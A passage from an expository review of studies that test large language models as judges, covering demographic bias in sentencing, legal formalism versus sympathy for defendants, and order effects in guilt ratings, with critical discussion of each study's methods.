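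A more basic limitation is that Sun and colleagues varied the defendant's race but not the ratings. A model may form an overall impression of the defendant that affects both the ratings and the verdict, and the two would then be correlated even if neither influenced the other.

The ratings may also have influenced the verdict only because the researchers asked for them. A language model's next word depends on all the text before it, including its own earlier answers. Once it has written that the defendant is a typical offender, a high guilt rating becomes more likely. The pilot study left out these questions and also found a bias against White defendants, so the questions did not create the bias. But they could still have made race appear to affect the guilt rating through the earlier ratings.

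The rating for shame is especially hard to interpret. It was meant to measure the black sheep effect, which depends on belonging to a group, and a model has no race. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the question may be a poor measure, and suggest that a model could reproduce the effect because its training text contains judgments by people who showed it.

A stronger test would change the ratings directly, for example by replacing a model's answer of 3 with a 6, letting it continue from there, and checking whether the verdict changes. This would show whether the rating affects the verdict when the model has to give a rating, but not what happens when it isn't asked for one.

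### A large audit of Chinese cases

A single transcript can't show whether a bias extends to other crimes. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, used 1,100 real criminal judgments from China. They varied 65 details, which they call labels, by inserting short statements such as "Defendant is female." The labels describe the defendant, victim, judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer or court procedure. They have 161 possible values in total, so the dataset contains 177,100 versions (161 × 1,100).

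The researchers prompted each of 16 models to act as a judge and give a sentence under Chinese criminal law. They excluded cases in which the law makes the varied detail relevant. For example, they did not vary the defendant's occupation in cases of official corruption, because holding public office is part of the offence. Most of the analysis covers 15 models at a temperature of 0.

Hu and colleagues measured three things:

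- Inconsistency is the share of cases in which the model's output changes when a label changes, averaged over all labels.
- Bias is a systematic shift in one direction, such as longer sentences for women than for men in otherwise identical cases.
- Imbalanced inaccuracy is a difference between groups in how far the model's sentences are from those the real judges imposed.

A model can be biased without having imbalanced inaccuracy. In the paper's invented example, the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, but a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. The model is biased against women, but its error is 50 months for both groups.

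To measure bias, the researchers used a regression that compares each case only with other versions of itself:

ln(sentence in months + 1) = baseline for the case + effect of the label + random error

The logarithm turns the effect into an approximate percentage, so a coefficient of 0.10 means a sentence about 10% longer. For each model, the researchers counted the labels with a statistically significant effect. With a threshold of 10%, about one test in ten will appear significant by chance, so they also calculated whether the total was too high for chance to explain.

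The number of labels with a significant effect was too high for 14 of the 15 models. It ranged from 12 for LFM 40B, the one exception, to 39 for Microsoft's Phi 4. Demographic labels produced more significant effects than the other labels. The table converts the published coefficients for the defendant's gender and ethnicity into percentages for nine of the models.

| Model | Women compared with men | Ethnic minorities compared with Han Chinese |
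|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 11% longer | 12% shorter |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% longer | 10% shorter |
| Mistral NeMo | 8% longer | 13% shorter |
| GLM-4 Flash | 6% longer | 9% shorter |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | 4% longer | 6% shorter |
| GLM-4 | 3% shorter | 2% longer |
| Phi 4 | 3% shorter | Not significant |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4% shorter | Not significant |
| LFM 7B | Not significant | 4% longer |

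Gemini Flash 1.5 would sentence a woman to about 67 months for a crime that would get a man 60 months. It would sentence an ethnic-minority defendant to about 53 months for a crime that would get a Han Chinese defendant 60.

Hu and colleagues' coefficients show that five of the models in the table gave women longer sentences and three gave them shorter ones. This does not support their claim that models affected by gender generally treat women more leniently, as human courts do. The five models that were harsher on women were also the five that were more lenient towards minorities, so sympathy for disadvantaged groups would not explain both patterns well.

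The paper makes a similar claim about *hukou*, China's household registration system. It cites research showing that courts punish rural migrants more severely and says that the models tend to do the same. But the inserted sentence specified whether the defendant's registration was local or from another province, not whether it was rural. In the detailed results, GLM-4 and Phi 4 gave slightly longer sentences to defendants from another province, while Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Small 3 gave slightly shorter ones. None of these effects was much above 2%.

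Poverty had a more consistent effect. Most of the affected models gave shorter sentences to a defendant without savings than to one with a million yuan, by up to 12% in Mistral NeMo. LFM 7B gave the defendant without savings sentences about 8% longer.

Some of the largest effects came from details unrelated to the defendant. When the prompt said the judge had no savings, LFM 7B's sentences fell by about 40%, while those of Gemini Flash 1.5 rose by about 12%. There is no human baseline for this effect because case files don't normally disclose a judge's finances. A model may also give weight to such an unusual detail simply because someone included it in the prompt.

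The number of labels with a statistically significant bias is a poor measure of how unfair a model is, because it depends on how reliably the researchers can detect an effect as well as on the effect's size. The more a model's answers vary at random, the larger a bias must be to reach significance. This probably explains why Hu and colleagues found fewer biased labels at a temperature of 1 and in models with more inconsistent answers. A model with 12 biased labels could therefore be less fair than one with 30.

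The inconsistency measure also doesn't subtract the changes that would occur between two runs on identical text. At temperature 0, inconsistency was between 7% and 22% for all but two models. At temperature 1, it rose to between 28% and 84%. Much of that increase must come from chance, because the labels were the same at both temperatures.

The models also predicted real sentences poorly, missing by about 65 months on average. Models with smaller errors tended to show bias on more labels. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the models learning patterns in past judgments, including unfair ones, but greater reliability could produce the same correlation. Hu and colleagues found no significant effect of a model's release date or country of origin, and larger models were no less biased. But all 16 models were released between January 2024 and January 2025, and most were small, so these results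 are weak evidence about current models.

### Theft cases in Poland

Two Polish studies used much simpler cases. For *Bias or Justice?* (2025), Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka wrote an indictment in Polish for the theft of a smartphone from a shopping mall. They varied the defendant's gender, birthplace or education and submitted 50 to 100 indictments per group to Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B or Gemma 2 9B. For *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments* (2025), they combined gender with the number of children, from zero to five, for 50 invented people, which gave 600 prompts each for Llama 2 70B and Mixtral. They also tested the effect of the stolen item's value.

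The table gives the mean prison sentences in months. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if gender had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Study | Model | Women | Men | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bias or Justice?* | Mixtral 8x7B | 6.58 | 8.86 | 0.098 |
| *Bias or Justice?* | Llama 3.3 70B | 5.85 | 6.00 | 0.182 |
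| *Bias or Justice?* | Gemma 2 9B | 4.48 | 4.97 | 0.669 |
| *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability* | Llama 2 70B | 5.53 | 5.67 | 0.270 |
| *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability* | Mixtral 8x7B | 6.78 | 7.51 | 0.307 |

Men received longer sentences in all five comparisons, as they usually do in human courts, but none of the differences was significant. *Bias or Justice?* nevertheless reports significant gender bias, while the later paper concludes that both models avoided it. Neither conclusion is well supported. The only significant gender difference in the first paper was in Llama 3.3's suspended sentences, and the absence of a significant difference does not prove equal treatment. Mixtral's sentences for men ranged from 0 to 40 months for the same theft, so a real difference of a month or two would be hard to detect.

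The figures for suspended sentences are hard to interpret. Llama 3.3 gave women an average of 20.85 months and men 23.36. In the later study, the researchers entered zero when the model did not mention a suspension, so a lower average could mean shorter suspensions, which would be lenient, or fewer suspensions, which would be harsh.

Birthplace had a clearer effect on Gemma 2. Women born in cities in the Middle East or Africa received average sentences of 2.38 months, compared with 4.49 months for women born in Warsaw (p = 0.006). Men's sentences followed the same pattern, averaging 3.67 and 4.98 months. The model was therefore more lenient towards defendants born abroad, whereas Struniawski and colleagues cite American research in which Black and Hispanic defendants receive harsher sentences for property crimes. The birthplace results for Mixtral are unusable because most of them are almost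 identical to those for Llama and conflict with Mixtral's results in the gender experiment.

Education and social status varied together, since each level of education came with a matching job and wage. This experiment tested only Mixtral. It gave defendants with a law degree 5.32 months on average, compared with 7.44 for those with an economics degree and 7.97 for those with a secondary technical education. Both differences were nominally significant (p = 0.03 and 0.011), but four groups allow six comparisons, and neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for that many. The leniency towards law graduates also conflicts with the result of Sun and colleagues, whose models were harsher on the defendant with the more prestigious job.

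The paper reports that Llama 2 gave slightly longer sentences to defendants with more children, with the average rising from 5.28 months for those with none to 5.90 for those with five. It reports the same averages, correlation and p-values for the value of the stolen item. At least one set of figures is probably a copying error, so it is unclear which detail affected the sentence. The abstract also says that models treated mothers differently, but the results include no test of this.

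The researchers excluded 35 responses from Llama 2 and 40 from Mixtral in the gender experiment because they were refusals or made no sense as judgments. One of them was a fragment of computer code that set the sentence at six months for a woman and eight months for anyone else. This was the most explicit gender bias in the study, but the statistics do not include it.

### Names and other indirect signals

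A defendant's name may suggest race, but also social class, religion, family origin or, because names go in and out of fashion, age. Changing the name can therefore change several details of a case at once, whereas changing a stated race or ethnicity changes only one. If a model gives longer sentences to defendants with certain names, that difference alone isn't enough to identify which association is responsible.

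Names are still worth testing because almost every case file includes them, while a file may never mention race. An indirect signal may also reveal a bias that an explicit statement would suppress, as in the judges' experiment with briefly flashed words. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study of dialect by Hofmann and colleagues. Language models convicted speakers of African American English more often than speakers of standard American English and recommended harsher punishments for them, although the text never mentioned race. In the mock trial, by contrast, the models were more lenient towards Black defendants. The two studies used different models and cases, so the contrast doesn't prove that indirect signals cause more discrimination. Dialect can also suggest class and region as well as race.

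Researchers can separate these associations by using many names for each racial group, asking people beforehand what class and age each name suggests, and matching the groups on both. Adding versions that state the defendant's race would show whether a name has the same effect as an explicit statement. If the names changed the model's sentencing but the explicit statements did not, the model might be responding to class or origin, or it might be treating race differently when it is only implied.

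The Polish researchers used many names to keep the results from depending on one invented person, not to test ethnicity. A foreign birthplace does not establish ethnicity either, since a defendant born abroad may have Polish parents. The result for Gemma 2 therefore measures a response to place of birth, although *Bias or Justice?* presents it as an effect of ethnicity.

### Why the direction varies

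Stereotypes about particular crimes could make the same model harsh towards a group in one case and lenient in another. Sun and colleagues cite research in which people saw sexual assault as more typical of White offenders. Struniawski and colleagues cite a Canadian experiment in which Black defendants faced harsher judgments for car theft. If models have learned these associations, they should be harsher on White defendants in sexual assault cases and on Black defendants in car theft cases. The mock trial covered only one crime, so it can't test this prediction. The Chinese audit covered many crimes but averaged the results across them for each label, so opposite biases could cancel out.

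Training may also affect the direction of the bias. Developers train models to avoid discrimination, which could make a model especially lenient towards groups it associates with unfair treatment. This would fit the shorter sentences for ethnic minorities in five of the Chinese audit's models and for foreign-born defendants in Gemma 2. It fits less well with the longer sentences for women in the same five models, unless training overcorrected for the leniency that courts often show women. Comparing a model's decisions on the same cases before and after this training would provide much better evidence, but none of the four studies did this.

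The law and the social setting also matter. "Ethnic minority" in a Chinese case covers many different groups and has different associations from "Black" in an American one. Countries differ on which personal circumstances a judge may consider, and where the law allows leniency for parents, a shorter sentence for a parent is not a bias. Struniawski and colleagues treat the number of children as irrelevant under Polish law, but they note that courts often regard parenthood as a reason for leniency because prison separates children from the person who cares for them.

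Llama 2 and Mixtral were trained mainly on English text, and Struniawski and colleagues cite evidence that such models partly process other languages through English. A model that sentences a defendant in Warsaw may therefore apply associations it learned from British or American writing about crime.

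## Sympathy for the parties against what the law requires

An experiment that varies only a random number or a defendant's race can show that the detail matters, but not how its influence compares with the law's. To compare the two, researchers must also vary the law. Spamann and Klöhn did this with US federal judges in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), and other researchers have since given the same case to a language model.

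### A war-crimes appeal on one question of law

The judges were attending a programme at Harvard and had 50 minutes to decide the case on a tablet. Each acted as an appeals judge at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann expected the tribunal's law to be new to them. The defendant was his country's most senior officer. His army had supplied ammunition, fuel, training and officers' pay to a separate armed group in Bosnia, and he knew that the group was attacking civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. The study's *Online Appendix* (2026) reproduces the materials.

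The only question on appeal was whether help counts as aiding and abetting only if it is "specifically directed" at the crimes. The prosecution conceded that the defendant must be acquitted if the law required specific direction. The answer would be the same for any defendant, whatever his character.

Spamann and Klöhn tested four combinations of two defendants and two precedents. The sympathetic defendant was Ante Horvat, a Croatian general who expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later became vice-chairman of a Croatian-Bosnian reconciliation commission. The unsympathetic defendant was Borislav Vuković, a Serbian general who expressed no regret. He later chaired the United Serbia Party and advised his government on Serb victims of "Albanian persecution".

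The precedent was a decision that the same tribunal had supposedly issued two weeks after the trial judgment. One version used *Šainović*, under which specific direction is not required, so it supports the conviction. The other used *Vasiljević*, which describes an accomplice's acts as specifically directed to assist a crime, so it supports an acquittal.

Both precedents were weak, and the briefs gave the judges reasons to set them aside. The defence pointed out that the officer in *Šainović* had helped members of his own army and had been at the scene of the crimes. The prosecution argued that the court in *Vasiljević* had not been trying to define aiding and abetting.

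The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent (presumably percentage points). The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's characteristics. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

Only 31 judges took part, and about 15 decided each defendant's case, so the gap of 45 percentage points corresponds to roughly seven decisions. Its 95% margin of error is about 30 points in either direction. The defendant probably influenced the judges, but the effect could be much smaller or larger than measured, and the precedent could have had a fairly large effect that the experiment missed.

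It is also unclear what the judges were responding to. Horvat differed from Vuković in nationality, politics and regret, and he had met NATO officials to help enforce a no-fly zone against Serbian violations. American judges may have seen him as an ally rather than a man who deserved sympathy.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the judges with 91 students from elite US law schools who decided the same case. The students' decisions depended strongly on the precedent but not on the defendant, the opposite of the judges' result.

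### The same appeal decided by GPT-4o

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but the defendant's portrayal did not, so GPT-4o resembled the students rather than the judges. Posner and Saran call it a formalist judge, meaning one that decides by the legal rule or precedent alone, regardless of sympathy for the parties.

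The model and the judges worked under slightly different conditions. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, discuss the study in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025). They list the contents of the file as the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the trial judgment and the statute. The judges' briefs linked to the original documents, which were too long to read in the time allowed. A judge short of time may rely more on a general impression of the defendant, while a model processes the whole file.

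GPT-4o's training text probably also included the tribunal's law, which the judges were supposed to be unfamiliar with. But prior knowledge alone would have led to the same decision under both precedents. The model's decision changed with the precedent, so it must have used the precedent in the file.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o judge more like a human. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that the chatbot Claude drafted and they lightly edited, describes some of the prompts. In one, they asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they told it explicitly to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. In the January 2025 version of their paper on the experiment, they reported "little success" with such prompts, and in the October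 revision they reported none.

According to the summary, formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. The failed prompts are weak evidence for this conclusion, because other prompts might have worked and the behaviour could have come from training rather than architecture.

A larger study found that instructions can change how much weight models give to law and justice. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, using about 50,000 decisions from six experiments. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just, while people balanced the two.

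Katz and Zamir also tried prompts like those of Posner and Saran. Asking a model to consider sympathy for the litigants, or to predict what judges would decide, made it somewhat less formalist, though it remained far more rigid than people. The models can therefore respond to considerations outside the legal rule but, unlike people, they seem not to weigh those considerations against the rule unless told to.

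Following the law also doesn't mean reading it literally. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) tested how people and models apply simple rules whose wording and purpose can conflict. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to keep noisy pets from disturbing its customers. A well-behaved guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while a squawking parrot does the reverse.

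Their first experiment compared 115 people with four models, including GPT-4o. A rule's wording and purpose both affected every model's judgment of whether someone had broken it, as they did people's. The same was true of new cases written after the models' training data ended, so the models cannot simply have been repeating published answers. In these cases, breaking the wording had an estimated effect of about 2.6 to 3.5 across the models, and defeating the purpose about 2.4 to 3.2, so the models gave the purpose nearly as much weight as the wording. However, a rule's purpose is a legitimate legal consideration, unlike the defendant's likeability in the war-crimes appeal.

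### A car accident and the law of two states

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism*, repeated a different experiment, Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought* (2022), which gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. The accident had connections to both Kansas and Nebraska, so the judges first had to choose which state's law applied. The choice mattered because one state's law appeared to cap the damages.

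The experiment varied three factors, which Klerman and Spamann list as the state where the judge was sitting, the places where the accident happened and the parties lived, and whether the materials favoured the plaintiff or the defendant in sympathy. The judge's own state determined how to choose the law:

- Wyoming applies the law of the place where the accident happened. This is a rule, because one fact settles the question.
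- South Dakota applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. This is a standard, because the judge has to weigh several connections. Here it pointed most naturally to the state where both parties lived.

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained the judges more than the standard did. They found no evidence that sympathy influenced the decisions. In their 2021 version, they had claimed stronger evidence for the effect of rules and reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

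*Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023), a shorter account, also reports that judges leaned towards the plaintiff under both the rule and the standard. Judges who should have applied the modern standard also tended to decide as if the older rule, based on where the accident happened, still applied.

In the accident case, sympathy had no measurable effect on the judges, but they departed from the law anyway. That case was much closer to their ordinary work than the war-crimes appeal and involved about twice as many judges. The result complicates the conclusion one might draw from the appeal alone, that judges follow their sympathies and models follow the law.

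In *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 chose the legally correct outcome in 100% of runs, compared with 52% for the judges. The model was equally reliable under the rule and the standard. The judges complied more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models did. Posner and Saran see a clear trend towards strict formalism in newer models. They leave open whether this makes the models better or worse than judges.

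The judges could have scored 52% without guessing, even though random guessing between two outcomes would give a similar score. If the cap applied in half of the versions, a judge who always awarded full compensation would be right half of the time. The reported lean towards the plaintiff suggests that a preference for full compensation explains at least part of the score.

The score also depends on what counts as an error. Posner and Saran follow Klerman and Spamann in counting any departure from the law as one. They concede that under a standard, a judge who reaches a different result may be using the discretion it allows. This defence is weaker for judges in Wyoming, whose rule left no discretion, or for judges in South Dakota who applied the wrong test.

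### When the law leaves a range

In the war-crimes appeal, the conviction could be either upheld or overturned, and in the accident case, one of two state laws applied, so neither case required much judgment about amounts. For *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Sierra Liu instead used vignettes in which the model had to give a number. She tested five models and aimed for ten usable answers per version.

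Only one of the tests involved setting a criminal sentence:

- Victim: the models rated the trustworthiness and moral character of a student, Lucia, on a nine-point scale. In one version, a classmate borrowed her iPad and returned it; in the other, the classmate broke it. People tend to rate victims as more moral, although being harmed reveals nothing about someone's character.
- Employer: the models decided whether a company had discriminated against its employees and how much it should pay. The company was either ordinary or prestigious.
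- Occupation: the models sentenced a doctor or a receptionist who had stolen from patients.
- Credentials: an expert witness from Yale or Ohio State testified about the defendant's mental state, and the models rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10.

The table shows the differences between versions. The company ratios and the sentence differences follow from the mean answers in the paper.

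| | Victim's rating minus non-victim's | Award against prestigious company ÷ award against ordinary one | Doctor's sentence minus receptionist's | Death-sentence rating, Ohio State minus Yale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | +0.9 | 1.98 | +2 months | +0.3 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | +1.4 | 1.57 | −1 month | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.5 | 2.11 | +13 months | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.7 | 2.02 | No usable answer | No usable answer |
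| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.9 | 3.07 | −3 months | +0.1 |
| Human baseline | +0.5 | 3.00 | +8 months | +1.5 |

The employer's prestige had the clearest effect. Every model awarded more against the prestigious company, and three of the five awarded about twice as much. The human figure comes from an analysis of real cases, in which prestigious companies may also have differed in size or conduct, so it is not closely comparable with the models' results. Prestige can also suggest wealth, which may properly affect the award where the law allows punitive damages.

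Gemini's individual awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Liu reports means without standard errors. There were about ten answers per version, so a few extreme awards could account for much of Gemini's ratio.

In the victim test, all five models showed an effect at least as large as the one in humans, but the test measured moral ratings, not punishment. This would be a judicial bias only if a court let its view of the victim affect the sentence.

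A related test asked for ratings of a sexual assault victim's character. People rate the victim about one point lower if she first consented to intimacy and then withdrew her consent. Liu concludes that the models did not penalise victims in this way. However, only the two ChatGPT models gave usable ratings for both kinds of victim, and both rated every victim 9.0, the top of the scale, so the ratings could not show whether either model favoured one kind of victim over the other.

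Occupation had little effect except in DeepSeek, which gave the doctor a sentence about a year longer. That may not be a bias either, because a doctor who steals from patients abuses a position of trust, and many courts treat this as a reason for a longer sentence. The expert's university affected the models much less than it affected people.

### Does a settled rule make the difference?

A possible explanation for all these results is that models are formalists when a legal rule settles the outcome but respond to irrelevant details when the law allows a range of outcomes. GPT-4o ignored the defendant's character when deciding a point of law. The models awarded higher damages for discrimination when the company was more prestigious, and no rule fixed the amount. The sentences in the Chinese audit and the verdicts in the mock sexual assault trial also called for judgment and also changed with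 details about the defendant.

Some of the results fit the explanation poorly. The sentence for stealing from patients left plenty of room for judgment, yet occupation made little difference in three of the four models that answered. South Dakota's standard leaves more room for judgment than Wyoming's rule, but GPT-5 made no errors under either. The accident case is a weak test of the explanation, though, because the standard still led to a choice between two states, and the researchers treated one of them as correct.

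The answer format might produce the same pattern without any difference in how the models treat the law. A small influence can shift an award or a sentence, as the dice shifted Jev's, without changing a yes-or-no verdict.

Posner suggested another explanation in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He argued that models learn the "official story" of law because they train on the formal reasoning in judicial opinions and have no access to the motives behind it. If judges sympathise with a defendant but write only about precedent, a model trained on their opinions would learn to discuss precedent and ignore the defendant.

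This account makes a different prediction about sentencing. Judges openly discuss remorse, character and personal history when they explain a sentence, so a model could learn from their opinions to take these details into account. Whether a detail influences the model would then depend on whether judges admit to considering it, not on how much freedom the law gives them. This account has difficulty explaining the effect of the company's prestige, since a judge would hardly give it as a reason for a higher award.

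The war-crimes file could help separate these explanations if the same model decided on the conviction, gave a probability that it should stand, and then set a sentence. Horvat's expression of regret would have to be removed, because regret may lawfully reduce a sentence. If the model gave both convictions the same probability but Horvat a shorter sentence than Vuković, the reason could be the official story or the room left by the law. A lower probability for Horvat would mean that sympathy had influenced the model's view of his conviction without changing its yes-or-no verdict. Varying a detail that judges never mention when sentencing, such as the prestige of the defendant's former school, would then test the official story on its own.

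A model can have more freedom without its answers becoming more erratic. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced defendants in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. But a model that gives nearly the same sentence each time it sees the same case can still lengthen or shorten that sentence when an irrelevant detail changes.

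### Error or discretion

*Heart Versus Head* (Rachlinski and colleagues, 2015) points out that judicial oaths require judges to put their feelings about litigants aside. The public expects this too. By this standard, something went wrong in the war-crimes appeal, though the error is visible only in the difference between the groups. Both precedents were weak, so a judge could reasonably have upheld the conviction or overturned it, and no individual decision was clearly mistaken. But the meaning of aiding and abetting cannot depend on whether the defendant is a remorseful Croat or an unrepentant Serb.

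By contrast, Posner and Saran defend judges' departures from the law. In a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote, they write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". They argue that legislators and earlier courts cannot foresee every case, and that a judge can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral, social or policy consequences. In their paper's summary, they also doubt that there are many cases where strictly applying the rules is preferable.

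Posner and Saran also use the students' results to argue that GPT-4o is a worse judge than experienced professionals. GPT-4o decided the appeal much as law students did, and hardly anyone thinks students are better judges than professionals.

The argument based on the comparison with students is weak, because professionals can be better judges overall without being better at every part of the job. Experience may improve how judges assess witnesses, run a trial or foresee the effects of a ruling without reducing the influence of a defendant's nationality. Students, whose exams reward the careful application of precedent, may be better at this task.

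The argument for discretion is stronger, but the war-crimes appeal does little to support it. Discretion is valuable when a judge departs from a rule because following it would be unjust in the case at hand. Horvat's later work on reconciliation did not make it less just to hold him responsible for supplying the armed group. A judge might reasonably have worried, as the defence argued, that a conviction would expose every leader who arms an ally to prosecution, but that concern applied equally to Vuković.

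The judges' departures from the law are easier to defend in the accident case. A judge who awards full compensation despite a cap may think it unfair for an injured person to receive less because of where the crash happened or where the parties live. That objection doesn't depend on liking the plaintiff, which fits the finding that judges favoured plaintiffs regardless of sympathy. But the legislature presumably considered such plaintiffs when it enacted the cap, and a judge who ignores the cap replaces the legislature's decision with a personal one.

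Posner and Saran describe GPT-4o as following the law more accurately than the judges, but an expert reader might have given either precedent little weight. *Vasiljević* supported the defence only through a passage that, according to the prosecution, came from a discussion of something else. If GPT-4o relied on it simply because it was the most recent decision in the file, the model deferred to precedent without the skill to judge how much a precedent is worth. Spamann and Klöhn's design cannot distinguish this from sound legal reasoning, because it included no strong precedent for comparison.

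Judges who dislike a rule also have options short of disobeying it. Norton told Rapoport that she would hold her nose and follow binding law even if the result set a bad precedent. She might then add a footnote explaining her disagreement or urge the appeals court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers that they may regret insisting on a ruling, and suggests that they settle. An experiment that records only the final decision would count her as a formalist.

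In his lecture, Posner gave another reason to prefer people for cases that could go either way, even if they decide no better. He said he would rather have "a human to flip the coin", because people could then argue about the result.

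## The order of evidence, interim verdicts and wording

A court could hide a defendant's name or race from the person deciding the case, but it has to present the evidence in some order. An order effect is a change in judgment caused only by that order. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) tested Polish legal professionals for this effect. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) then tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on the same cases. Both studies also tested whether an interim rating of guilt changes the final rating.

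Under the rules of probability, the sequence makes no difference:

P(guilt | evidence A, then B) = P(guilt | evidence B, then A)

In these experiments the researchers varied the order of the evidence themselves, so the order gave no information about the case. If a lawyer had chosen it to signal which evidence was strongest, a reader might reasonably give it weight.

### Polish judges, lawyers and lay people

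The six vignettes summarised real Polish criminal cases. Each began with the charges, followed by one part that pointed to guilt and one that pointed to innocence, in either order. A retired prosecutor and a retired defence lawyer had checked which way the evidence pointed.

The participants were 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence lawyers and 40 people with no legal background. They rated each defendant from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty) after reading both parts. In three of the six cases, they also gave an interim rating after the first part.

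Final ratings were higher when the incriminating evidence came last, which psychologists call a recency effect. Converted to the ten-point scale, the difference was about 1.3 points for judges, 1.9 for lay people, 1.1 for prosecutors and 0.7 for defence lawyers. The groups did not differ significantly, but with so few prosecutors and defence lawyers the study could easily have missed a real difference.

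The interim rating made the recency effect stronger. People who had already rated the first part ended up closer to innocence when the exonerating evidence came last, and closer to guilt when the incriminating evidence came last. Wojciechowski and colleagues call this the Evaluation Bias. People might instead be expected to defend a view they have committed to. The paper cites a 2001 experiment by Carlson and Russo in which mock jurors did this, interpreting later evidence to fit their tentative verdict.

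Wojciechowski and colleagues took their prediction from quantum probability, which uses the mathematics of quantum physics without implying anything about physics in the brain. In this theory, answering a question changes the state of mind that later evidence acts on. Ordinary probability theory does not specify how an interim answer should change a later one.

Qiao and Lagnado found an even sharper contrast in a study of 159 people. Those who gave a single judgment at the end showed no order effect, while those who gave one after each step showed recency. This could help explain the conflicting results of earlier research on order effects in legal judgment.

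The Polish participants read the cases at home, so nobody could check that they followed the intended order. In a supervised follow-up with psychology students, both effects appeared in the first session. Only the order effect appeared in a second session three weeks later, when many students recognised the cases.

### The same cases given to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2

Bessis and colleagues used an English translation of the cases. For each run, the software randomly chose the case, the order of evidence, and whether to ask for an interim rating. Each model completed 720 runs per prompt, close to the 715 final ratings in the human data. The table gives the mean final ratings under the basic prompt. The order effect is the mean with incriminating evidence last minus the mean with it first.

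| | Interim rating? | Incriminating first | Incriminating last | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| Humans | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o showed a larger order effect than people did when it gave one rating, and an effect of about the same size as theirs when it gave two. GPT-5.2's effect was between a quarter and a third the size of the human effect.

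The 0.23 figure is imprecise. The software drew the cases at random, so the groups did not receive exactly the same mix, and guilt ratings differed far more between cases than between orders. Without an adjustment for this, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25, which is larger than the difference. The overall order effect in GPT-5.2 is better established because it was significant under all four prompts in the study.

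Bessis and colleagues repeated the basic experiment at a low temperature of 0.2. The average ratings for each version of each case correlated almost perfectly with the earlier ones (0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2), so they infer that chance in the models' word choice did not cause the biases. This is weak evidence for GPT-5.2, because the cases differed so much that the correlation would have been about 0.99 even if the effects of order and interim rating had disappeared.

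The outcome was a rating rather than a verdict. Ratings and verdicts can diverge, as they did in the mock sexual assault trial, so a shift of one or two points on a ten-point scale might not change many verdicts.

### Why an interim rating made GPT-4o harsher

Subtracting the final ratings without an interim rating from those with one gives its effect in each order:

| | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last |
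|---|---|---|
| Humans | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| GPT-4o | +0.70 | +1.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.04 | +0.33 |

In people, an interim rating moved the final rating towards the evidence they read last. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating in both orders, by about one point on average. Bessis and colleagues call GPT-4o's pattern a measurement bias to distinguish it from the human one. GPT-5.2 was in between: its final rating barely changed when the exonerating evidence came last and rose slightly when the incriminating evidence did.

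The interim rating widened the gap between the two orders of evidence in people and in both models, by amounts that did not differ significantly. GPT-4o therefore differs most clearly from people in the general rise in its ratings, which would work against defendants in either order.

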